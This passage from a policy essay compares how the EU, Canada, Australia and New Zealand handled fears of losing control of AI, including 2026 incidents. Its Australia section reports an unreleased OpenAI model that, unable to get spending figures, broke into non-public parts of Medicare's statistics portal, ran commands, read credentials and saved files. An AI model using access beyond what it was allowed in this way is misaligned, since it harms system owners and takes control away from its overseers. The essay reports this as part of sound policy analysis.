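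The EU isn't entirely without a lab, because Mistral, Europe's leading developer, is in France. The AI Office doesn't seem to have taken its view of the danger from Mistral, although the 2023 fight over the AI Act gave some reason to expect the company to make the EU institutions calmer. Mistral's leaders thought the extreme risks were exaggerated, and it was among the companies invited to the workshops. The final code still named loss of control, and Mistral signed it.

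### What Brussels knew about the 2026 incidents

The AI Office sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In one set, it asked developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitored models after release. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that the EU had enough tools to deal with AI systems that escape control, according to the Arabic-language news site Arab48.

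Lawyers were less sure, as Constantin reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). One doubt was whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Signatories to the code are also asked to manage risks during development, but the code can't extend the law.

Virkkunen sounded less confident in November. She told reporters in Lisbon that the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the companies had been filing incident reports, but Brussels still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen added that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents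 were doing.

That admission makes Virkkunen's October claim look overconfident, because the power to demand information is of limited use when the company doesn't have the information. She wasn't relying on friendship with a local lab, so officials can apparently overestimate their legal powers without such ties.

The Commission also suffered a cyberattack, which it detected on 22 October but confirmed only in November, after Politico had reported it. Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026) quotes a spokesman calling it "a misuse of an AI tool". The attack can't explain the August requests, though it may have made officials more impatient with the labs by November.

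### Canada's worried scientists

The influence of worried scientists is easier to separate from that of frontier labs in Canada than in most countries, because Canada has prominent worried scientists but no frontier lab. Bengio works in Montreal and Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto. The federal government has supported AI research for decades, and Bengio sat on its advisory council on AI. The country's best-known developer, Cohere, sells language models to businesses but is well behind the frontier. The two influences still overlap somewhat, because Hinton worked for Google, a frontier developer, for ten years until 2023.

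Both men began warning loudly about loss of control in 2023, but their new fears can't have inspired the government's AI bill, which was introduced in June 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. The bill was mostly about harm and bias from systems used in important decisions. Bengio urged members of Parliament to pass it, but it lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

The clearest sign of concern was the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024. The government gave it C$50 million over five years, about 2% of a C$2.4 billion package for AI. Most of the package was for computing power. Ministers took the danger seriously enough to study it, but spent far more on helping Canadian companies and researchers build and use AI.

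In 2025 Canada's ministers turned further towards growth. In June Evan Solomon, the country's first AI minister, said the government would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation and more on the economic benefits. Ministers had easy access to two of the most respected scientists in the field, who were still worried about loss of control, but this was not enough to keep the issue near the top of the government's agenda.

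The main reason may be that a trade dispute with the United States had made growth more urgent. Ministers also had a reason to listen to Cohere, which the previous government had promised up to C$240 million. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, had told The Guardian in 2023 that talk of doomsday distracted from present dangers. His position resembled Mistral's, but there is no public evidence that he changed Solomon's mind. Solomon may also have thought that Canadian rules would do little to control American models.

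Bengio and Hinton have arguably influenced European law more than Canadian law. Bengio helped write the EU code. Hinton signed a letter in June 2025 urging Brussels not to give in to industry pressure over the code, according to CAIDP's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code*, and he addressed EU leaders in Dublin in November 2026. European officials could turn the scientists' advice into rules much more easily than Ottawa could, because they had an Act in force and needed to fill in its details.

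Canada made all of these decisions before the incidents of summer 2026. They show how much scientists' arguments could influence a government before any lab's agents had visibly escaped.

### An agent on Australia's Medicare portal

In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, OpenAI asked an unreleased model to find out how much the government spent on medicines for skin diseases in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. When the model had trouble getting the figures, it broke into non-public parts of a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano* reports that the model ran commands, read internal files and credentials, and saved files of its own. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model saw any patient's records.

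The break-in happened on 18 June. OpenAI discovered it in August, while reviewing its training incidents after the attack on Hugging Face, and emailed a publicly listed government address on 10 September, 84 days after the break-in (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026)). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public later that month and raised it at the United Nations.

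OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites. The company's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney for a parliamentary hearing on 6 October and apologised. He agreed that the break-in might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He said staff had treated the matter as technical, so they contacted their technical counterparts instead of ministers (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

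The incident fits the European definition of loss of control better than the one in the *International AI Safety Report*. OpenAI failed to reliably direct its model, but nothing suggests it would have struggled to shut the model down.

Australian politicians were angry. Jo Briskey, who chairs the parliamentary committee on AI, called the incident "utterly unacceptable", and Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay. Both were complaining about a company's conduct, and a government might have said the same after any foreign firm's data breach. Neither is reported to have said that AI might escape everyone's control, though Albanese decided to raise the case at the United Nations, which suggests he thought it mattered beyond Australia.

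The government set up a task force, began reviewing its own IT security and considered making companies report AI-related cyber incidents. In August, before the government knew about the break-in, 44% of Australians surveyed by JWS Research already saw AI as a risk, and only 17% saw it as an opportunity. In late 2025 ministers had announced a national AI safety institute but stepped back from plans for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI. The break-in seems to have revived the case for regulation more than it created new fears.

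The incident also brought Australia closer to the labs. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft sent representatives to the hearing, and OpenAI said it would set up a local task force on managing the risks. It had also told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, down from 84 days. So in Australia alarm led to contact with the labs, which is the reverse of the alarm view. The government still wanted American AI companies to invest in the country, so it had the same reason for restraint as Britain.

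### New Zealand stays calm

New Zealand has no frontier lab and, at least until 2025, showed little sign of fearing loss of control of AI. In a 2024 Cabinet paper, ministers chose a "light-touch" approach that relied mainly on existing laws, with new rules only to help innovation or deal with acute risks. The national AI strategy of July 2025 aimed to get businesses to use AI. Its headline estimate, that generative AI could add NZ$76 billion to the economy by 2038, came from a report by Accenture and Microsoft, an example of how a government can depend on technology companies based elsewhere for its view of AI.

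Ministers had heard about the danger by May 2024, when New Zealand joined a statement at the Seoul AI summit that mentioned models evading human oversight and copying themselves without permission. The statement seems to have had little effect on policy at home. That may be reasonable for a country of about five million people, since stricter rules there would hardly change how American or Chinese companies train their models. The strategy came out a year before the attack on Hugging Face, so it doesn't show what ministers thought afterwards.

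### Rules cost less without a lab

| Government | Contact with frontier labs | Main message | Institutions | Binding action on loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Drafting workshops, then formal questions | AI must stay under human control | AI Office | AI Act, with fines |
| Canada, to 2025 | Little on record | Safety research, then growth | Safety institute | None |
| Australia, to October 2026 | Hearing after the break-in | Anger at the break-in and the delay | Safety institute, task force | None; considering mandatory incident reports |
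| New Zealand, to 2025 | Little on record | Wider use of AI | No safety institute | None |

These governments look less afraid than Britain did under Sunak or Burnham, judging by what their leaders have said. Britain also has the strongest institution for testing AI, but the EU has gone further in regulating AI by law than Britain, the United States or China.

The European law is weaker evidence of fear than it looks, because most of the companies it covers are American. Europe loses relatively few jobs and little tax revenue if they earn less or slow down. Regulating them can still cause Europe other problems. The US government sent the Commission a letter opposing the code, Kroet reports, and a developer could keep its best models out of Europe.

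Canada, Australia and New Zealand have no frontier lab to lose either, yet none of them had passed such a law, so the lack of a lab can't be the whole explanation. The size of the market probably matters more. A developer can't easily give up hundreds of millions of European customers, but it would lose little by withholding a model from New Zealand. If Australia makes incident reports compulsory, that will be only weak evidence that its government fears losing control of AI, because OpenAI has already said it would welcome the rule.
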